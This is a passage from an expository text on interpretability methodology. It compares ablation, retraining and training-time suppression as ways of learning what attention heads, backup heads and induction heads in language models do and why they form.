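Once researchers know that a network uses tagging, a natural next step is to remove the induction head and see what happens. But "the network without the induction head" can mean three different things:

- Ablation: researchers switch the head off in the trained network and leave every other weight as it is.
- Retraining: they switch the head off and then train the network further.
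- Training without the head: they keep it switched off from the first step of training.

The toy network with two paths shows how much the results can differ. When both paths started out equal, path A ended up supplying 93% of the output and path B 7%. Here is what happens if A goes, when the target is 1:

| Experiment | Output without A | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.07 | The run question: what A supplied on this input, and what the other parts do in its absence |
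| Retraining | 1 | Whether gradient descent can replace A, starting from the network as it now is |
| Training without A | 1 | The training and advantage questions: whether B would have formed, and how well it would have worked |

The network can work without A once training has strengthened B, though we might conclude otherwise from the ablation alone.

Retraining and training without A give the same result here because B is the only alternative, but in a larger network the results might differ. Retraining starts with thousands of components that have adapted to the induction head, so the quickest repair may be to rebuild tagging in another head. A network that never had the induction head might also learn tagging, since its other heads could still do so. To get a network that uses position look-up, researchers may have to block the tagging mechanism itself rather than a single head.

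The language model experiments in this section all keep the weights fixed. They can provide a lot of evidence about the run question, but even there the results need careful interpretation.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the last word, "Mary". The researchers built the sentences from 15 templates and measured the margin by which the model's logit for the correct name exceeded its logit for the other name. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. The average margin was 3.56, and a margin of that size makes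 "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, using a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes:

- Duplicate-token heads, previous-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns later heads away from "John".
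- Three Name Movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two Negative Name Movers lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Eight Backup Name Movers copy the name if the Name Movers are gone.

The induction heads' output in this circuit mainly indicates where "John" first appeared, unlike in the Marta Kowalski example. When the researchers altered the position information in the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the margin fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the margin fell less than 8% as much. So GPT-2 small does send positions from one head to another, as position look-up would require, but here it uses them to avoid a name rather than find one.

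Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Ablating all three Name Movers reduced the margin by only 5%, although they had expected a serious loss. They then found the eight backups by looking for heads that directly affected the output after this ablation.

The backups also show a weakness in the usual tests of a circuit. The full circuit, run alone, reached 87% of the model's margin, a shortfall of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backups and the Negative Name Movers came within 0.1 of the model's margin, so a test of faithfulness gives no reason to include the backups. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two margins. The margins stayed close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads.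 But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the circuit still lacked parts that matter once certain others are missing.

### Which claims explain use?

Most of what Wang and colleagues claim about these heads concerns their roles. Only two claims try to explain why the model has them:

| Claim | Kind of claim | Support |
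|---|---|---|
| Name Movers copy the name they attend to | Role | The name is among the head's top five outputs over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
| S-inhibition heads turn the Name Movers away from "John" | Role | Patching them moves the Name Movers' attention back towards "John" |
| Backups copy the name when the Name Movers are gone | What this network does after ablation | Ablation of all three Name Movers |
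| Negative Name Movers hedge, which avoids a very high loss when the model is wrong | Explanation of use, by an advantage | Speculation |
| The backups exist because of dropout | Explanation of use, by training history | Hypothesis |

The claims about components' roles are accurate enough to predict new mistakes, even without an explanation of why GPT-2 small learned the circuit. If the model finds the answer by ruling out whichever name occurs twice, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%.

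Testing the claim about hedging would require a comparison with a network that never had Negative Name Movers. If these heads are useful for hedging, that network should have a higher loss when it picks the wrong name. Ablating them wouldn't be a fair test, because the other heads have learned to work against their opposition.

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network at each step, so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. It may have encouraged backups in GPT-2 small, but networks can evidently develop them without it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout.

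### How much of the loss other components make up

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. They then compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the answer's logit if nothing else changes. The total effect is how much the logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers respond.

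The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from later layers of neurons, which normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the neurons.

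McGrath and colleagues looked at whole layers and one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit fell by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$.

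Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much that the researchers were reluctant to summarize it as a single percentage. Even for the same head, self-repair might be almost absent on one word and more than make up for the head's removal on another, so that the model did better without it. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relation between the size of that effect and how much worse the model did when the head was removed.

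Rushing and Nanda think this is tolerable for researchers who only want to know which heads belong in a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so halving their measured effect wouldn't hide them. That argument is reasonable for a circuit studied over varied text but less so for narrow tasks, as the three Name Movers show. It also doesn't help researchers measure how much a head contributes.

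They also mention that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. They call this anecdotal, but it is a reason to doubt that a typical induction head has a backup like the one imagined for Marta's surname.

### Takeover, relief and rescaling

A small drop after ablation can come about in at least three ways, and they mean different things.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of takeover. They copy the name when the Name Movers don't, so the network has another way to produce the answer.

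In other cases, ablating a head also weakens later components' opposition to it. Suppose a head raises a word's logit by 1, and later neurons respond to its output by lowering the logit by 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda count the other 0.7 as self-repair, but no other component has replaced the head's function, and the network may have no other way to perform it. The head and the neurons' response to it together added only 0.3, so the ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution, which the direct effect of 1 overstates.

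Transformers rescale their activations before producing the output. Removing a head often makes the total activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They also examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling can respond to the head's removal. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head had been supporting that word.

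*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tries to separate these causes by dividing self-repair into weaker suppression, rescaling and the response of all remaining components. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL are ablated, the paper attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to the remaining components. Compensation also appears when some heads' weights are stored at very low precision, which damages the heads without switching them off.

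Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the Name Movers and their backups. On their sentences, ablating the three Name Movers lowered the margin from 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from adding up the heads' individual effects. To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues compare two ablations of each candidate head $u$:

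$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after the Name Movers} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

A head that matters equally in both conditions gets a score of zero. By this score, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues then removed the Name Movers while holding the highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs. The margin fell sharply, which is good evidence that those heads do the repairing. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any method that measures heads one at a time in the intact model.

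Is a backup really dormant, though? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components respond all the time. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. Instead of simply removing this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). Within that range, a later component's contribution to the answer followed roughly a straight line:

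$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component opposes the signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin by 2.1 in the intact model, but came to support the answer as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads their method could be applied to followed the line, and all seven opposed the Name Movers' signal.

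This is compatible with a head that looks dormant. If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1, the head contributes nothing on a normal run and 1 when the signal is gone. It responds in the same way in both cases, so it hasn't switched on. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues propose this as one. Their proposal seems premature, because they selected components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and 13 of the 81 still failed the test. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but they studied a particular judgement, not late heads on general text.

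### Sudden and lasting damage

A similar problem arises with the zebra finches that Hu and colleagues cite. Suddenly silencing the song region would, taken alone, suggest that the bird needs that region to sing, but its recovery after a permanent lesion shows that it can sing without the region.

Ablation in a network resembles the sudden silencing because the rest of the system has no chance to adapt. Retraining is less like the bird's recovery, which might come from learning to sing in a new way or from the disrupted circuits returning to normal by themselves. A network with fixed weights can do neither. Its other components respond within a single run, and would respond identically if the run were repeated. This self-repair is therefore a poor guide to how well the network would recover with more training.

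Ablation can understate a head's importance because of self-repair, or overstate it by disrupting the rest of the network. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation may put a network into a state that no input could produce and that the later layers weren't trained to handle. They recommend replacing a head's output with a realistic value rather than zero. This makes ablation a better test of the trained network, but it doesn't show what the network would have learned without the head.

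### Causes that ablation misses

These difficulties arise because researchers who ablate a component and look for a change in the output assume that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains two ways this assumption can mislead them.

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If we tested the throws one at a time, we would conclude that neither broke the bottle. A network could behave like this if two neurons were active and each was enough on its own to drive a third to its maximum. Removing just one would change almost nothing, so a search that tests neurons one by one would miss both.

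The backups are a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy didn't break it, although his rock would have if hers hadn't. The Name Movers are like Suzy in that they have a large direct effect on the answer, but ablating them does reduce the margin a little. Researchers can find the backups by removing the Name Movers first. But when two causes act together, researchers may not know which pair to test, and the number of possible pairs and larger groups grows very quickly with the number of components.

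Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown a clear case of two sufficient causes acting together in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, so each component makes some measurable difference, which limits the objection. But redundant causes could be more common for some kinds of information than for others, and ablation would then consistently miss the same sorts of components. Mueller suggests also testing whether activating a component on an input where it is normally inactive can produce the behaviour.

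The other problem is that in a chain of causes, C can depend on B and B on A without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the boulder didn't save the hiker's life, since without it there would have been no danger.

In a circuit, too, an early component may matter a great deal to a later one but make little difference to the final answer, perhaps because it also triggers something that cancels its effect. Researchers who keep only components that change the answer will leave it out. Mueller found an example in how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. A circuit found earlier contained a feature for "the next number" with nothing leading to it. Mueller searched for whatever affected that feature, rather than the final answer, and found that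 features for single numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

Reading a circuit diagram as a series of causes can be misleading, because each arrow may be correct even when the answer does not depend on the path leading to it from the first component. Mueller notes that inferring this dependence from the individual arrows is safe if all the influence has to pass through one intermediate component that the first can fully control, but a transformer usually has many routes.

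### Every subset of twelve neurons

In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, the model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about who killed the father of the Lion King's main character. Removing 18 neurons changed its answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference. In response, Yavuz (2026) asked in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. If the group is small enough, researchers can test every combination.

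Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The main experiment used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" The models had to find the intermediate answer, France, before reaching Paris. For each model, Yavuz studied only the questions it could answer. He took the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question of where the tower is and patched them into the last position of the two-step question.

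| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that was enough | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Switched questions where two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

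Separate subsets were more common when the model had been less confident in its answer. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the original margin was below 4, and for 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so it needs testing on new questions. The pattern makes sense, because a small change is enough to alter an answer when the margin is small.

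These separate subsets are closer to the opposite of the Suzy and Billy case, in which removing one of two sufficient causes changes nothing. Here, altering either subset changes the answer, so "Paris" depended on both, but more than one intervention can produce "France". The result adds to the evidence from tiny networks that a successful test need not single out one explanation, but it doesn't show that the model has two separate mechanisms for finding capitals.

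Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that ablation can mislead. He selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for reworded and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons seem to matter for knowing capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other countries, nothing changed, because the activations were almost the same for every question. The model relied on a nearly constant signal, with no sign that it carried information about a particular country.

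In the two-step experiment, patched values from an unrelated question did lower the margin, often by most of its original size. Some of the switch from "Paris" to "France" may therefore come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the intermediate one. The study is also a small pilot. The 12 neurons are only those that Yavuz's selection method found, and for the separate subsets he checked only the model's preference between two words, not its written answers.

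### What interventions establish

All of these experiments change something and observe a result, yet they support different claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: some activations differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. This shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model uses the information.
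- Intervention: changing those activations makes the model refuse more often on the tested prompts. This shows an effect on those prompts, but not that researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence of one kind doesn't establish a claim of the next kind, and Joshi and colleagues apply this principle to circuits. Researchers often conclude that a circuit is the key cause of a behaviour when they have shown only that a chosen ablation changes the behaviour on the prompts they used. The Name Movers, Yavuz's constant neurons and the separate subsets are all examples of the gap between these two claims.

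They also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is too pessimistic about claims like "If this head's output had been zero, the model would have said 'John'." Researchers can easily check such a claim by running the network again on the same prompt with the same weights, setting the head's output to zero, and reading the result. This is possible because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, the whole causal structure of a network is known, down to the individual weights.

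The pessimism is more justified when the claim uses human concepts. Researchers can't test "If the model had recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused" until they know which change in activations amounts to recognising harm, and several changes may fit the evidence. Claims about training are also hard to test, because retraining a large model for every head of interest is impractical.

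### Consequences for the four views

The main lesson for the role view is that a component's role must be measured separately from the damage done by removing it. Cummins's definition can accommodate backups, because it makes functions relative to the capacity being explained. Copying "Mary" may not be a backup's function when we explain how the intact model completes a sentence, but it is when we explain how the model still completes it without its Name Movers. Deployment functions are harder to assign, because nobody deploys GPT-2 small with three heads missing. If a backup has a deployment function, that function must come from something the backup does in the intact model.

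Researchers comparing rival explanations need to include interventions on several components at once. An explanation that mentions the backup heads and one that omits them may predict the same result for every single-head ablation, and differ only when the Name Movers are ablated together.

On the comparative view, ablation usually makes the wrong comparison, because it compares a head with zero or with its own average rather than with another mechanism. The indirect-object circuit is a partial exception, since the alternative is already in the network. Without the Name Movers, the rest of the model kept 95% of its margin with no training. Some of that may be due to weaker opposition, and a margin on 15 templates isn't the training loss. Even so, it would be hard to argue that GPT-2 small uses the Name Movers on these sentences because they are much better at the job than anything else it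 has.

Defenders of the historical view might say that training kept the backups in case other components failed. McGrath and colleagues offer a version of this explanation for their own model, which they call conjecture. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, it would help to have others that can fill in. No components are ablated, however, when people use the network. A simpler possibility for GPT-2 small is that training kept the backups for ordinary work on other sentences, and that their usefulness after an ablation is a side effect. Rushing and Nanda report that on general text the backups sometimes move names even while the Name Movers are intact, and that the backups began to copy names when given the activations that the Name Movers normally read. To decide between these histories, researchers would have to track the backups through training and see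 what they were doing as they developed.

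## Whether components exist because of what they do

GPT-2's backup heads copy a name when the Name Movers are removed, but they may have persisted through training for some other reason. Any component may exist because of what it does now, but it may also be a leftover that helped only early in training, or a side effect that never helped and formed along with something that did.

These explanations predict different results if researchers suppress the component while the network is learning:

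| Why the component is there | Suppression throughout training | Suppression only late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Its present effect | Higher final loss, unless something else can do the job | Higher loss, unless something else can take over |
| Help it gave early on | Slower early learning, and perhaps a worse final network | Little lasting difference |
| A side effect of something else | No harm, and perhaps a benefit | No harm, and perhaps a benefit |

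In the toy network, path A grew because it reduced the error, yet a network trained without A performs just as well. So if suppressing a component does no harm, this shows that the network can perform well without it. It doesn't by itself show that the component's effect had nothing to do with its growth.

### The prinia's eggs

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra compares the problem to one in ornithology. The prinia is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles unique to each bird. European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests.

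The evidence for Swynnerton's explanation came from comparisons, because looking at eggs in a nest could not have settled the question. The eggs of the cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have more individually distinctive markings than those of other birds, and egg markings are more elaborate on continents where such parasites have a longer history. When host species spread to islands without parasites, their eggs gradually lost their intricate markings.

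Saphra argues that studies of finished networks have the same weakness as the camouflage theory. Observation can pick out a side effect, and ablation can make a leftover component look important if other components have become entangled with it. Ablating a component can also do little harm even though the network needed it to reach its final solution, much as webbing might let an animal glide before its descendants evolve wings.

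### Suppressing syntactic attention structure

Saphra's main example comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), a study of BERT that she co-wrote. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. One head might connect verbs with their subjects, and another verbs with their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. Earlier researchers had observed it in fully trained models and found that pruning the specialised heads did more damage than pruning others.

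Chen and colleagues measured the structure by finding, for each word in a sentence, the other word that an attention head linked it to most strongly, counting attention in either direction. They then checked whether the first word depends grammatically on the second. They used the best head for each type of grammatical relation and calculated the percentage of words linked correctly. To measure grammatical ability, they tested the model on pairs of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it rates the acceptable sentence as more probable, so guessing would score 50%.

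In ordinary training, the structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, while the loss was falling steeply. Grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. But across 25 fully trained BERT models with different random seeds, the amount of structure was unrelated to either the loss or the grammar score. Saphra suggests that the models may not have differed enough in structure to affect behaviour.

Chen and colleagues then intervened by adding a term to the loss:

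$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, and the sum covers all pairs of grammatically connected words. For each pair, $\gamma_{ij}$ adds the strongest attention that any head gives in one direction to the strongest in the other. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. These are averages over three runs:

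| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Permanent suppression raised the loss and kept grammar scores low. The table gives a reason to doubt that the penalty simply slowed all learning. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had about the same loss as ordinary models after 100,000, but they scored 62% on grammar, compared with 74% for the ordinary models. The evidence is limited because there were only three runs and the 62% has a standard error of five points.

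Promoting the structure made the models acquire grammatical ability earlier but left them much worse at predicting words. BERT evidently needs some of this structure but doesn't benefit from maximizing it.

Brief suppression gave a small advantage at 100,000 steps, which had disappeared by 300,000. The timing of the penalty's removal mattered more. At around 6,000 steps, the suppressed models began to improve by another strategy, which seems to rely more on distant words and less on neighbouring ones. When the researchers removed the penalty well before then, the structure still appeared, and did so sooner, but when they removed it long afterwards, the usual sudden rise never came. Models did worst when the penalty was removed while the other strategy was forming. BERT can therefore learn a different mechanism, and a few thousand steps of training can determine which one it learns.

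These results make it hard to call the structure a side effect. But they don't show whether the trained model still uses it, because Chen and colleagues suppressed it either throughout training or only at the start. The results could have been the same if BERT needed the structure to learn grammar but no longer uses it. The earlier pruning experiments suggest that finished models do use it, but entanglement could explain those results too.

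### When late suppression does no harm

The cat neurons that Saphra described to Quanta show why the late test is needed. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised this kind of class selectivity while training image classifiers. Accuracy rose by more than 2% in one network. In another, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, or almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy in every model they tried. These results suggest that class selectivity is a side effect.

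*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) varied when the penalty on selectivity began. Starting it at the beginning of training made the network significantly worse, while starting it after five passes through the data made little difference. Selective neurons apparently help early in training and then remain after they stop being useful. The two studies' results conflict on the effect of suppressing selectivity from the start, perhaps because they suppressed it to different degrees.

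### Eight induction heads where one would do

Adding a penalty gives the network a second objective, which training trades off against the first. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method that they call clamping. They set chosen activations to fixed or calculated values at every training step and trained the rest of the network with those values in place. They took the idea from optogenetics, which uses light to control an animal's neurons.

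Their two-layer transformer received a handwritten character and its label, then a second character and its label, then one of the two characters again, and had to output that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. An induction head can solve the task by finding the earlier copy of the character and copying the label that followed it, just as it copies "Kowalski" after "Marta".

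All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. In the finished network, switching off the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by 1%, and switching off any other head barely lowered it. Head 3 on its own reached 98% accuracy. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer. Each network learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat later than the full network did.

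The network has eight induction heads even though the task doesn't require that many. The extra heads made learning faster. Each head could still have formed because its copying lowered the loss, and the heads' contributions do add together in the trained network. As with path A in the toy network, the heads aren't side effects just because they can be suppressed without harming performance.

The explanation also depends on whether we ask about a particular head or a kind of head. The task explains why the network has induction heads at all. When each head was the only one active, Head 3 learned fastest, which may be why it became the strongest when all eight were active. Every head had the same task, so Head 3's lead probably came from its starting weights.

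### Why the heads appear suddenly

The network spent a long time guessing between the two labels and then improved abruptly. Singh and colleagues explain such jumps with a model in which several quantities multiply together. In its simplest form, the output is $abc$, the target is 1, and the loss is $(1-abc)^2/2$. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

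If all three start at 0.1, $a$ initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. If researchers clamp $b$ and $c$ at 1, $a$ initially grows at a rate of 0.9, about ninety times as fast, and the loss falls smoothly. Without the clamp, each part grows slowly while the others are small, and then all three speed up together.

Singh and colleagues looked for the corresponding parts of an induction circuit by clamping its operations one after another. Giving a first-layer head perfect attention to the previous item left the sudden drop in loss much as before. When they supplied everything the first layer does for the circuit, the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They concluded that three subcircuits set the timing of the drop: one tags each item with the one before it, one matches the tags, and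 one copies the label to the output.

When Singh and colleagues increased the number of possible labels, copying took much longer to learn but matching did not, although earlier work had mostly treated copying as the easy part. Increasing the number of characters slowed the learning of matching without affecting copying. Either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit.

This makes it harder to say whether a component exists because of what it does. Tagging lowers the loss only if another head reads the tags, so the tagging head is explained by an effect of the whole circuit. Suppressing only the tagging head would also remove the benefit of the other heads in the circuit. How far these results extend to large language models is uncertain, because the network was tiny and the data artificial.

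A component won't necessarily form just because it would be useful. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), small transformers made almost no progress on one task in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct pattern, training succeeded in under 1,000. The pattern would have been just as useful without the bias, but training hadn't found it.

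### Removing the reward instead of the component

The birds that lost their egg markings suggest a different experiment. They had moved to islands where the patterns no longer helped, but nobody prevented them from laying patterned eggs.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did something similar to language models with a billion parameters. Whenever a pair of words had already occurred in the text, they left the second word of the repeated pair out of the loss. The model still read "Marta Kowalski" the second time, but got no credit for predicting "Kowalski". This removed 31.7% of the words from the loss. (Strictly, the pairs consist of tokens, which may be parts of words.)

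The resulting model had fewer and weaker induction heads. After 5,000 steps, it completed 13.3% of random repeated sequences, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model trained with the same number of words left out at random scored 93.5%, so the decline came from which words were left out, not how many.

This is the most direct evidence here that induction heads form because they copy. However, Şahin and colleagues made copying harmful, rather than only removing the reward for it. They left out every case in which an induction head would have copied correctly, so anything it could copy at the positions that still counted was wrong. Their model became worse at repeating natural text as training went on, which fits this interpretation.

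The researchers also tested whether a model needs induction heads to develop other abilities. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. Over 34 tasks of this type, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, averaging 22.1% against 15.1%. Strong induction heads may be unnecessary for learning such tasks, even though the heads and the ability to do the tasks usually both develop early in training. The main results come from one random seed per condition.

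Researchers can also pick the wrong effect when explaining why a component exists. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which language models do worse than chance on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The models already promote the repeated name, but the mechanism that later suppresses it is still weak. Promoting "John" causes the error in these sentences, so it can't have developed because it helps with them. It probably helps elsewhere, since a name that has occurred twice in a text often occurs again.

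### Suppression changes everything that follows

All these experiments face the objection that suppressing a component during training also changes the gradients for every other weight, so after thousands of steps the suppressed and normal networks may differ in many other ways. For example, the suppressed BERT models lacked syntactic attention structure, but they had also learned an alternative strategy in its place.

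The penalty was also less selective than its name suggests, because it discouraged attention between grammatically connected words in every head, whatever the head used that attention for, and those words are often neighbours. Chen and colleagues concede that they may have changed some closely related factor, but reply that whenever they shifted the onset of the structure, the improvement in grammar still came after it. This is good evidence that the improvement is linked to the structure they measured or something very like it, but not that it is linked to that exact structure.

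Researchers who study grokking have become more cautious for similar reasons. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an intervention on a network's activations during training and lists side effects, such as altered gradients, that could account for the result. Earlier versions called the evidence "causal", but the current one calls it "interventional".

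Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a better way to think about the objection. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, and say that most interpretability work neglects the ultimate causes of the structures it finds. But they warn that the answer depends on what one holds fixed. For example, to find which training texts are responsible for a behaviour, we could shuffle the texts and retrain many times, or we could ask how each text affected one particular model, given the order in which that model was trained on them. Later texts tend to have more influence, so the two methods can give different answers. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse the two.

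The same distinction applies to suppression. If we ask what this training procedure produces when a component can't form, changes elsewhere in the model are part of the answer, so the objection doesn't apply. Those changes are a serious problem if we ask what the component contributes to one finished model, because we are comparing it with a different model that may have compensated for the loss or got worse in unrelated ways. Chen and colleagues' results are much stronger as an answer to the first question.

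Biderman and colleagues are more confident about evidence from development than this allows. They say researchers can be confident in a link if they confirm the association throughout training and across different settings. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, is more careful about a case from his own research. In a small model, some heads began to attend to the word that settles an ambiguity, such as "marinated" before "lamb", just as the model became able to tell the meanings apart. Trott points out that this timing doesn't show that the heads were responsible, so he and his coauthor ablated them at every checkpoint. Ablation had no effect early in training but later impaired the ability, though less in larger models. Ablating a head at every checkpoint shows when it began to have its effect, but not whether training kept the head because of that effect.

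### A test for one component

Starting the intervention late avoids much of the difficulty, because the networks being compared share everything up to that point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that public model families such as Pythia now come with intermediate checkpoints and, in Pythia's case, publicly available training data. Researchers could take a late checkpoint with a strong induction head and continue training three copies of it:

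- In the first, they leave out of the loss every word at which the head has something to copy, whether the copy would be right or wrong.
- In the second, they leave out the same number of words at random.
- In the third, they keep the ordinary loss but hold the head's output at an uninformative value.

If the head fades in the first copy and survives in the second, its copying kept it there. This inference requires a penalty on large weights, because a useless head could otherwise remain indefinitely. If the head survives in both copies despite the penalty, something other than copying is maintaining it. The third copy tests whether the network needs the head. If the loss rises and then recovers, other components can replace the head, but it may still have been kept for its copying.

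To explain how the head arose, researchers would have to repeat the first two conditions from the beginning of training, with several seeds. If induction heads fail to form without the reward and fade when it is later removed, their copying explains both their origin and their survival. If they need the reward to form but stay strong for a long time without it, despite the penalty, copying explains only their origin. Şahin and colleagues' experiment covers the beginning of training, although it complicates the question by making copying harmful. It doesn't show what keeps an induction head in a model that already has one.

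## Whether the winning mechanism can be predicted by comparing it with its rivals

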